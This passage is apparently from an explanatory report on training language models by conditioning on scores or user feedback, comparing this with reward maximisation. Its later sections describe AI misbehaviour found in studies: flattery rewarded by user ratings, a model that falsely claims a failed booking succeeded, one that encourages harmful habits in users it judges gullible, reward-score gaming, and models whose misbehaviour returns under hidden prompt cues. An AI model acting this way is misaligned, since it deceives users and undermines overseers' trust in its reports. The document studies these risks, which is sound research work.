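| Closest policy from the more consistent version | 3.01 | 0.100 |
| Transformer trained on ordinary policies | 4.64 | 0.120 |
| Transformer trained on consistent policies | 2.86 | 0.091 |

One transformer trained on consistent policies followed commands slightly better than the whole collection of policies it learned from. Its average error of 2.86 is still above the researchers' standard of 2, partly because no policy had reached the outermost targets. These figures measure how closely commands were followed, so they don't show whether the transformer's runner is as fast as the runners controlled by the policies it imitates.

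A developer could treat stories the same way, with labels for setting, narrator and tone, and train on a good example of each combination. A user who wanted ten different stories would then request ten different combinations. The method can vary only the labeled features, and ten requests with the same labels might still produce very similar plots.

### A score for originality

The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, a setting that gives less likely tokens a better chance, but this can make the text incoherent. Franceschelli and Musolesi propose scoring originality and value together. Their score, CoVO (short for "context-based score for value and originality"), uses a language model's own probabilities:

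> CoVO = log p(request | output) − log p(output | request)

The first term measures value, and is high when someone could easily guess the request from the output, as with a poem that is recognisably about the sea. The second measures originality, and adds more to the score when the model was unlikely to write that output. The researchers average both terms over tokens so that length doesn't decide the result, then rescale them to make them comparable. The following invented figures, which leave out the rescaling, show how the terms work together.

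| Response to a request for a sea poem | log p(request \| output) | log p(output \| request) | CoVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable poem | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Unusual poem about the sea | −2.5 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | −9 | −6 | −3 |

Gibberish is the least likely output, so it would score highest on originality alone, but it scores poorly overall because nobody could guess the request from it. Language models don't normally write a request after its answer, so the researchers add a question such as "How would you describe this text?" before measuring how likely the request is given the output.

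The study uses CoVO as a reward to maximise, not as a command. It trained Llama-3-8B with GRPO to write poems in a requested style and tone, then tested it on new prompts. The longest run of tokens copied from the public-domain collection fell from 68 to 6. Poems matched the requested tone slightly better, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.62 on an automatic scale, although the margins of error overlap. But they followed the rules of their form less well. Among styles with a fixed metre, the score for correct lines fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and for correct syllables from 0.13 to 0.05.

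Adding a KL penalty recovered some of the metre, with scores of 0.29 and 0.12, but the longest copied run rose to 22 tokens. The penalty helps preserve whatever variety the reference model has, but it can reduce novelty because it also keeps the new model close to outputs that CoVO scores as unoriginal.

On school-level mathematics problems, CoVO made the wording of solutions more varied and barely changed accuracy, which went from 78.0% for the original model to 78.1%. A measure of variety in meaning also hardly changed, from 0.6402 to 0.6403, so the solutions seem to differ more in phrasing than in method. On harder problems, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 33.3%, and adding a reward for correct answers raised it to 33.8%. The variety measures compare answers to different problems, so they don't show whether the model would find several solutions to the same problem.

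NoveltyBench is closer to what a user of a writing tool would want. A model writes ten responses to each prompt, and a program groups those that are essentially the same. The number of groups measures variety, and repeats add nothing to the quality score. CoVO raised both measures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with the larger gain in the number of groups. Adding the KL penalty improved quality further but reduced the number of groups. Franceschelli and Musolesi leave open whether their CoVO score agrees with human judgements of creativity.

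The gain on NoveltyBench was not guaranteed, because CoVO scores each output separately, using a fixed copy of the original model. A trained model could write the same unusual poem for every request about the sea and receive the same reward each time. To prevent this, the score would have to depend on the model's other outputs, for example by penalizing similarity to them.

CoVO could also serve as a label. A developer would score every training story for originality, write that score beside the readers' rating, and then ask for a high value of both, much as SteerLM users can ask for creativity. The training set might contain few stories with high values of both. If 200 of the 1,000 stories count as highly original and readers give five stars to 10% of them, only 20 stories qualify. The model would have to learn about originality mostly from stories that readers liked less, and about five-star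 writing mostly from stories that are less original.

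## What happens when user ratings are noisy or reward the wrong thing?

A model conditioned on ratings produces the kind of output that got high ratings, whether or not the output deserved them. Random mistakes in the ratings make requesting a high score less effective, because some outputs got high ratings by chance. Shared biases, such as a liking for flattery, do more harm because collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

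### What products collect

Users give feedback on purpose through star ratings, thumbs up or down, choices and comments. Products also record behaviour that may reflect a judgement, such as whether the user clicks, continues the conversation or comes back the next day.

Deliberate ratings are scarce. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied Meta's AI chatbot, where users can put a heart on a reply but only about 0.1% of replies get one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

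Users who react to a reply usually do so in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82% contained no judgement of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. They also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing details as feedback, so the amount found depends partly on the definition. Both studies found far more complaints than praise.

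Behaviour is more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret, because a user may leave when the answer was useless or when it solved the problem. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would stay. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

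### Who rates, and by what standard

If a developer treats every unrated output as a failure, the label mixes the quality of an output with the chance that anyone rates it:

> p(heart | output) = p(user reacts | output) × p(heart | output, user reacts)

Han and colleagues labelled their data this way, with 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. By Bayes' rule, a model asked for a heart would therefore write such messages twice as often as they appear in the data, even though saying goodbye doesn't improve the answer. Discarding the unrated messages would remove the first factor, but the model would then learn only from the people who react.

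Raters also use the scale differently. Suppose one reader gives five stars to half the stories they rate and another gives them to one in twenty. If the generous reader mostly reads ghost stories, a request for five stars will produce too many ghost stories. A developer can correct for this by ranking each reader's ratings separately, so that the top label means "among this reader's favourites".

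Ranking can't resolve differences in taste. Suppose 60% of readers give five stars only to short answers, the other 40% give five stars only to long ones, and the data contain both lengths equally often. A model asked for five stars will then write short answers 60% of the time. This will disappoint readers who like long answers 60% of the time and the majority 40% of the time. To match each reader's taste, the model also needs information about who is asking.

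In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) adapt a model to one person without asking for ratings. After the user replies to an answer, the program shows the model that reply and recalculates the probability of each token in the answer. If the user wrote "I said YES or NO only", the tokens after "YES" become less likely. The program then trains the model to make the same change without seeing the reply. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. A language model both simulated the user and judged the comparisons, and real people are probably less consistent.

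### The arithmetic of noise

The simplest model of a noisy rating is

> score = true quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and both are measured from their averages. The expected quality of an output with a given score is then

> expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If quality and error have equal spread, the fraction is one half, so an output rated 3 above average has an expected quality of only 1.5 above average. The rest of its score is probably lucky error, like the winning gambles that misled return-conditioned agents. The outputs of a perfectly trained model therefore also average 1.5 in quality if it is asked for a 3 or trained only on outputs with that score.

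Averaging several readers' ratings shrinks the error. In this table, quality and each reader's error have a standard deviation of 1, and the readers' errors are independent.

| Readers per output | Expected quality at a score of 3 | Outputs that score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.2% |

Requiring more readers to agree on a high score makes it more reliable, but fewer outputs then qualify, so the model has fewer examples to learn from. A score model can also make ratings more reliable, because it learns from many people's judgements and smooths out their individual mistakes. Neither method corrects an error that all the readers share, such as overrating confident answers.

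If rating errors are normally distributed, requesting a higher score still raises the expected quality of the output. Expected quality is 2 for a request of 4 and 3 for a request of 6, provided the data include scores that high.

### When extreme scores select errors

That relationship can break down if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse errors with heavy tails, which means that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of the paper concerns maximising with a KL penalty, but two of its theorems deal with conditioning on a score above a threshold t. In the heavy-tailed case,

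> average quality of outputs scoring at least t → average quality of all outputs, as t grows

The theorem assumes that quality and error are independent and that very high quality is much rarer than very large errors. Under those conditions, requesting an extreme enough score improves quality by almost nothing.

Two outputs that both score 10, in the table's units, illustrate why. One is very good and lucky, with a quality of 5 and an error of 5. The other is average, with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, the good output is about 70 billion times as likely, because a single error of 10 is so improbable.

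Now suppose the probability of an error falls with the fourth power of its size. An error of 10 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than average quality. A score of 10 is therefore about 17,000 times as likely to come from an average output as from one with a quality of 5. Requesting a more modest score can still work. Quality may rise with the requested score at first, then fall back towards the average as large errors account for more of the high scores.

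Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for independent errors with sufficiently light tails, such as normally distributed errors. If quality has no upper limit, it then rises without limit as the threshold rises.

Their tests suggest that some real score models have light tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open score model, to rate 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found nothing extreme. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

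Even when rating errors have light tails, asking for a higher score may not produce better outputs if the errors aren't independent of quality. Suppose, as in a counterexample close to one in the paper's footnotes, that readers misjudge only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. If their errors vary widely enough, nearly every extreme score belongs to a middling output, so asking for a higher score can't raise quality above that middle range. Real ratings could behave like this if people agree about excellent and terrible stories but disagree widely about ordinary ones.

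The heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply directly to star ratings, because a rating on a five-star scale can't be wrong by more than four stars. Unbounded scores are more vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors, such as counts of views or shares, where a few items can get most of the total. Capping the score removes the extremes but can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose developer caps the measured losses, which would remove the incentive to avoid huge losses.

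### Careless comments and shrinking answers

Luo and colleagues measured how much comment quality affects their feedback-conditional policy, the model they trained on comments about mathematics answers. GPT-5-nano wrote two comments on each answer, one in the style of an ordinary user and one in the style of a professional reviewer. The user comments were typically chatty and vague, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". The reviewer comments named qualities such as clarity and rigour.

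Training with user-style comments gave an average accuracy of 32.8% over five benchmarks, which is 2.5 points below the 35.3% for reviewer-style comments but 5.8 points above the untrained model. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford expert reviewers, but the test was easier than real use because GPT-5-nano had the correct answers. A real user who asks for help with a problem usually doesn't know the answer and may praise a wrong one.

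Even an accurate comment can reward the wrong thing. The favourable comments that Luo and colleagues requested during practice often included praise for concision. The model wrote shorter answers, the commenting model labelled them concise, and the next update made answers shorter still. This cycle continued through training, which also became less stable. When the researchers removed comments about length from the requests, answers grew steadily longer, which usually helps with mathematics because the model can work through more steps.

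Answers get shorter through the same compounding that increased the share of polished stories in the earlier example. If half the answers are short, and the commenting model labels 80% of the short answers and 20% of the long ones "concise", a model asked for "concise" answers writes short ones 80% of the time after one round and 94% after two. Compounding strengthens any trait that correlates with the requested label, including traits the developer never wanted more of.

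### Learning from real conversations

Several recent studies have trained models on what real users wrote. Peng and colleagues used the follow-up messages in WildChat to train a score model. A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Praise was so rare that the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. They then dropped the ambiguous level and trained on the remaining 186,000 examples.

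The 8-billion-parameter version scored 65.6% on a test of choosing correct answers, ahead of all eight established score models in the comparison, some of them much larger. But on RewardBench, an older and broader test, it scored 86.0%, behind the best rival's 95.1%. Training on the same amount of feedback from ten times as many users gave better results, perhaps because individual quirks then cancel out.

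In the same study, a few bad labels also did a lot of damage. Users often complain when a model refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only 572 labels based on such complaints, but this raised the share of test cases in which a smaller version of their score model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, the correction also lowered the model's accuracy in preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

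Liu and colleagues also found that users tended to praise a model for granting improper requests, and that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get past a model's safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that led to praise were the clearest and most demanding on average. Whether praise rewards excellent work or a safety failure can therefore depend on the product.

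Complaints may be more useful than praise, but the evidence is mixed:

- Wang and colleagues used replies that had drawn complaints as bad examples and fresh replies from their own model as good ones. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that used replies with satisfied users as good examples lowered it to 37.9. Older models had written those replies, however, so their quality may explain the fall better than the praise does.
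- Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. When GPT-4o-mini could read the complaint, the results were better in three of four comparisons on short questions but worse in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model less faithful to a request that is already clear.
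- Kleine Buening and colleagues applied their method to 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general answers and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard mathematics and coding problems. With 14,000 random conversations, the first figure rose only to 50.7% and the second fell to 13.4%.

These studies suggest that if the labels for score conditioning came from ordinary users, they would contain useful information, but a developer would have to sort them carefully to get at it. The studies don't test score conditioning directly, because the researchers didn't ask a finished model for a chosen rating.

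### When users reward flattery

Han and colleagues trained a score model on a million chatbot messages to predict which ones would get a heart. It predicted the overall popularity of new models well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

The researchers then trained language models to maximise a weighted mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested them on real users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

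| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised hearts from 1 to about 1.3 per 1,000 messages. Replies became more cheerful, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, the most strongly trained version answered every line of gibberish with another goodbye. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company, the areas where hearts had been most common in the training data.

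A more public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

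OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The test users' approval was weak evidence because it came from the same kind of judgement that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

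In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined the same risk in controlled experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with ordinary safety training, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

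The model learned harmful behaviour even when few users rewarded it. In the version with harmful habits, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward encouragement of those habits and described these users to the model as gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage them while giving other users sensible advice. The change barely showed up in standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led to subtler behaviour, such as talking the user out of the trip.

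The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to give exploitable feedback, so the results show what can happen if some users rate this way, not how many do. The assumption that some do is plausible, because users may enjoy having their views confirmed, may rate an answer before its consequences appear, and often can't check what the model did.

Meta, OpenAI and Williams and colleagues all trained their models to maximise approval, so their results show what the ratings reward but do not test conditioning. A conditioned model would learn from the same ratings, though. If flattering answers get more thumbs up, conditioning on a thumbs up makes flattery more likely, and a model that knows something about the user can learn which people reward flattery. The image generator conditioned only on beauty made attractive pictures but often ignored the prompt, which is direct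 evidence that conditioning can follow a one-sided score.

### A deployment that worked

LinkedIn uses its members' behaviour instead of ratings to decide when to notify them. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Decision Transformer that chooses between a push notification, an app icon badge and no notification. It replaced a system based on CQL, the return-predicting method from the earlier robot and Atari comparisons. The training data came from a week of the old system's decisions for 2% of users, with some random choices mixed in.

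Keeping several scores separate let the developers ask for more clicks without also asking for more notifications. Some scores estimate how likely the user is to click, one records actual visits, and others penalise sending too many notifications.

LinkedIn also changed how the model gets its target. Subtracting each reward from the target would not work here, because a click may come hours after the next decision. Instead, the model predicts the range of returns likely for this user at this moment, and the program sets the target at around the 70th percentile of that range. The target is therefore ambitious but well within the data. It also adjusts to each user, since a good week for an occasional visitor would be a poor one for someone who opens the app every hour.

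In week-long tests on 2% of users, the new system produced 0.72% more sessions than the CQL system while sending 1.68% fewer notifications, with no significant change in the click rate. Ocejo and colleagues also report the contribution of each step:

| Step | Sessions | Notifications | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version, same target for everyone in a group | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
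| Predicted targets | no significant change | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Longer history | +0.21% | −0.19% | no significant change |

Most of the extra sessions came from the basic version, while the predicted targets contributed most to reducing unnecessary notifications. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because the new system also had more information about each user. The developers had tried giving the same information to a CQL system, but its training became unstable. The tests were also short, and session counts don't measure whether people found their visits to LinkedIn worthwhile.

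In a series of separate tests on real users, Ocejo and colleagues raised the requested percentile for clicks, and the actual click rate rose with it.

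## Is conditioning on a high score safer than maximising it?

Proponents of conditioning consider it safer than maximising because a flawed score does less damage if the model doesn't search for ways to exploit it. A conditioned model imitates outputs that people produced and rated well, so it should be less likely to find a strange way to score highly. This argument is reasonable when the target score is modest and the data is good. However, conditioning is a special case of maximising with a KL penalty, and no published experiment seems to compare how often the two methods exploit a score when their outputs are equally good.

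### The case for conditioning

If a program adjusts the pixels of a picture to maximise an image classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, the result usually looks nothing like a cat. It is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that the classifier rates above any photograph. An image generator conditioned on the word "cat" draws an ordinary cat, because pictures of ordinary cats had that label in its training data.

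Proponents expect the same difference between agents. Suppose a robot's score measures only how fast it clears a table, and the people who demonstrated the task never broke a plate. A maximiser may sweep everything onto the floor because that is fastest. A model conditioned on a fast time imitates the fast demonstrations. If it learns only from recordings, it also can't break plates during training.

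Staying close to the training data makes a model unlikely to exploit flaws in the reward, but also unlikely to produce outputs much better than those in the data. For this reason, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* favours reinforcement learning when the goal is to exceed the training rewards.

### Three ways to choose the target

The protection that conditioning gives depends on how the developer chooses the target. The developer can fix a score that is good enough for the purpose, or use the score at a high percentile of those on record, which rises as the model improves. Quark does the latter with its token for the top fifth of its samples. The developer can also weight every output by exp(score / β), the rule that Kumar, Peng and Levine derived, so that higher scores always count for more.

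Suppose a reference model has written 10,000 outputs. Of these, 9,500 are ordinary and score 5, 499 are good and score 8, and one exploits a flaw in the scoring program and scores 20. A perfectly trained model would produce the following mixtures.

| Target | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The top 5% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 3 | 86.3% | 12.3% | 1.3% |
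| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.4% |
| The highest score, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Exponential weighting does badly here because one output with a large error in its score can outweigh thousands of accurately scored ones. Even with β at 3, where most outputs are still ordinary, the exploit is almost seven times as common as with the percentile target.

The fixed target looks safest only because this exploit can't score exactly 8. Requesting an exact score favours exploits that can control the score precisely. Suppose another exploit lets an agent set its own score, and the agent used it to get exactly 100 in one episode out of 10,000. If honest play gets exactly 100 only 1% of the time, a request for 100 makes the exploit about 100 times as common, or roughly 1% of episodes.

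### Quantilization

The percentile target is a form of quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a reference distribution by score and samples from the top fraction instead of taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents quantilization as a safer alternative to maximising when the score leaves out something that people care about. Its example is a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

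The guarantee takes one line. Sampling from the top 5% discards 95% of the probability and scales up the rest by 1/0.05, so for any output x,

> new probability of x ≤ 20 × old probability of x

If 1 in 10,000 of the reference outputs is disastrous, at most 1 in 500 of the quantilizer's outputs will be. That worst case occurs when every disaster scores in the top 5%. The same limit applies to average harm, so if the reference model does an average of $1 of damage per task, the quantilizer does at most $20. This limit holds even if nobody has defined or measured the harm.

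Conditioning on any event has a similar guarantee, because p(score | output) can't exceed 1:

> p(output | score) = p(output) × p(score | output) / p(score) ≤ p(output) / p(score)

A fifth of the stories in the collection have five stars, so asking for five stars can make any kind of story at most five times as common. Polished stories, for example, became three times as common. The guarantee is weaker for rarer scores. If only 1 output in 10,000 achieves a score, asking for that score can make some outputs up to 10,000 times as common, so a disaster that normally occurs once in 10,000 outputs could occur every time.

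The guarantee also assumes that the reference outputs are mostly safe and that the model has learned their distribution accurately. It covers only a single output. If each output has a 1 in 500 chance of disaster, a system that produces 1,000 outputs has an 86% chance of at least one disaster.

Best-of-N sampling, like conditioning, provides this guarantee. For example, a developer can have an ordinary model write 20 answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the 20 drawn, so its probability rises at most 20-fold.

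### Conditioning as a kind of maximising

The contrast between imitating and maximising becomes less clear once we ask what a maximiser with a KL penalty would do. Let p(x) be the reference model's probability of an output x, and p(c | x) the chance that x receives some favourable feedback c. Suppose a developer trains a new model π to maximise the logarithm of that chance, minus the KL divergence from the reference model:

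> J(π) = Σ π(x) log p(c | x) − Σ π(x) log [π(x) / p(x)]

By Bayes' rule, p(x) × p(c | x) equals p(c) × p(x | c). Combining the two logarithms and substituting gives

> J(π) = log p(c) − Σ π(x) log [π(x) / p(x | c)]
> J(π) = log p(c) − KL(π ‖ p(x | c))

The term log p(c) is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best π is therefore p(x | c), the reference model conditioned on the feedback.

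The story collection, with five-star rates of 10% for plain stories and 60% for polished ones, confirms this.

| Share of polished stories | Average log-chance of five stars | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference model) | −1.94 | 0 | −1.94 |
| 60% (conditioning) | −1.23 | 0.38 | −1.61 |
| 100% | −0.51 | 1.61 | −2.12 |

Luo and colleagues derive this result for written comments. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) prove a more general version in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. For any reward r, the best policy is proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x) / β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for an agent's whole sequence of states. When the reward is log p(c | x), the exponential becomes p(c | x) to the power 1/β. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, while setting it to 1/2 squares p(c | x), which is approximately what guidance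 at a strength of 2 does.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley attribute RLHF's success to its penalty for departing from the original model, rather than to maximising the score. Without that penalty, the optimal policy writes only the highest-scoring text, even if the score perfectly measures what people want. Some methods that aim for a similar target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways to fail, choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Conditioning can be safer than RLHF only if it is safer in one of these respects.

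### What still differs

The target distributions usually differ in how strongly they favour high scores. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero, which limits how strongly conditioning can favour any one output. Suppose an exploit always wins approval and an honest answer wins it a tenth of the time. Conditioning multiplies the exploit's odds against the honest answer by 10. A maximiser that uses raw scores of 20 for the exploit and 5 for the honest answer, with β at 1, multiplies them by e¹⁵, or about 3 million. But developers can give a maximiser a log-probability reward too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends basing rewards on the logarithm of an estimated probability, or at least giving them an upper limit.

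The training procedures also make different mistakes. Supervised training on labelled examples minimises KL(target ‖ model), which mainly penalises the model for leaving out things that the target contains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), which penalises the model for producing things that are very unlikely under the target. Suppose a model matches the target, except that 1% of its outputs are a kind of nonsense that the target produces with a probability of one in a trillion. KL(target ‖ model) is then about 0.01, and KL(model ‖ target) is about 0.22.

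That difference doesn't clearly favour conditioning. Supervised models keep more variety, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that this includes text no person would write, and suggests that RLHF's narrower outputs might even be safer. However, reinforcement learning keeps scoring new outputs, so it can find flaws in the score that a fixed set of examples never reveals.

Reinforcement learning can also stay close to its data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that discourages responses with little support in the data, whose quality a score model is likely to overestimate. In tests that used a separate "gold" score model in place of human judgement, this method reached the highest gold score, while most of the others eventually exploited the training score.

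Finally, a user can change a conditioned model's target after training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* counts this in favour of Decision Transformers, since the user can ask for a level of performance that the model is known to have. RLHF normally fixes the balance between reward and the KL penalty during training, but choosing among several answers can make it adjustable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. This closely approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and the developer can adjust the balance without retraining by changing the average number of answers.

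### What the experiments show

In the most suggestive experiment, a mathematics test by Luo and colleagues, a model trained to condition on comments matched the accuracy of one trained with GRPO. GPT-5-nano's scores for both models' answers rose sharply at the start of training, but the conditioned model's scores were later lower than the GRPO model's. Luo and colleagues conclude that conditioning avoids the gaming often seen with numerical scores.

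The conditioned model's lower scores have other possible explanations. GRPO trains directly on the score, so it should score higher even without gaming the measure. The additional points might reflect clearer explanations, which an accuracy test doesn't measure. If the GRPO model had learned to please the judge instead of solving problems, its extra score would have come with lower accuracy, but it didn't. The conditioned model also had a similar weakness, since its answers kept getting shorter when it was asked for concise ones.

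A better test would match the two kinds of model for true quality, then check whether their highest-scoring answers are as good as the scores imply. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about images. It compares reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training and uses an independent check to identify gamed answers. In many settings, the extra reward from reinforcement learning went disproportionately to those answers. When the reward checked only the format of answers about charts, reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold. But the supervised model had no score to condition on, so the comparison can't show whether conditioning on a high score would have led to the same gaming.

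The comparison of Quark with PPO comes closer, because both methods used the same toxicity score. Quark did slightly better overall, which is compatible with a small advantage for conditioning. However, the study did not test for gaming of the score or compare the models at equal quality.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that when a score model is accurate only for typical answers, best-of-N may choose an untypical answer that the model has overrated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer version of best-of-N on models that control robots. The program generates 75 candidate actions and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection and about 8 or 9 percentage points more with well-chosen settings, but most of that gain disappeared when the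 odds depended only weakly on the score. No setting was best for both task success and safety under every kind of scoring error, and the paper reports only modest protection.

### When repeated rounds make an exploit normal

A model that trains on its own outputs gradually changes the distribution it imitates. Suppose the model from the earlier example is conditioned on a top-5% score, generates 10,000 outputs, and trains on them in the next round. If the exploit always scores in the top 5%, its share can grow 20-fold each round. The last column shows what happens if half the data always comes from the original collection.

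| Round | Exploits, new outputs only | Exploits, half original data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 21% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Keeping the original data slows the exploit's growth but doesn't stop it. Proponents reply that gradual growth gives people time to notice the exploit and mark it down. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs has an 18% chance of seeing an exploit in the first round, but a 98% chance in the second if all the data are new. Review works only if the reviewer can recognise the exploit, which is harder for a subtle deception than for a broken plate.

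Critics doubt that the change would be gradual, because a capable model might learn from a single episode that far higher scores are possible and change its behaviour at once. Proponents answer that the model is trained to predict past outputs with the requested score. If 499 of the 500 best episodes were honest, a model that suddenly exploited the flaw every time would predict them very badly. That answer depends on a program setting the target from recorded percentiles. In the version of Schmidhuber's algorithm that sets the target at twice the highest reward so far, a single exploit that scored 20 would raise the next target to 40, which no honest episode had reached.

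*Conditioning Predictive Models* also describes fine-tuning a model on its own high-reward outputs as essentially the same as a direct reinforcement learning update. It therefore concludes that there is no reason to assume the fine-tuned model keeps the safety properties of one trained only to predict.

### Unusual requests and unfamiliar situations

Imitation offers little protection in situations the demonstrations don't cover. If the robot drifts into a position that the demonstrators always avoided, such as having its arm behind a stack of plates, the data don't determine what it does next. If it is asked for a score far above any on record, the data don't determine its behaviour even at the start. Extreme scores that do appear in the data may be mostly errors, as in the heavy-tailed case.

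*Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore describes the adjustable target as both useful and risky. It warns that Decision Transformers may be more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly, because a user can ask for a much higher score than the model can achieve. A developer can reduce this risk by having the program choose a target within the recorded range, as LinkedIn did, instead of letting users enter any number.

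### Bad examples on request

A conditioned model learns from bad outputs as well as good ones, so it learns to produce both. Luo and colleagues' model gave mostly wrong answers when asked for incoherent ones. This is harmless in mathematics, but a model trained on labelled scams or dangerous instructions could produce those too. Developers can fix the label at "good" and hide it from users, but the models of Korbak, Shi and colleagues still produced bad text under that label when another model searched for prompts that would elicit it.

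Research on inoculation prompting, a related training method, gives more reason for caution. The method adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour in the examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Like a bad label, the instruction is meant to tie the behaviour to a particular request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained this way can behave perfectly in standard tests but badly when a prompt contains certain cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that even harmless instructions, or ones that ask for the opposite behaviour, can act as cues. The strongest cues put the model in an internal state similar to the one produced by the original training instruction. Inoculation prompting still reduced how often the cues brought out bad behaviour.

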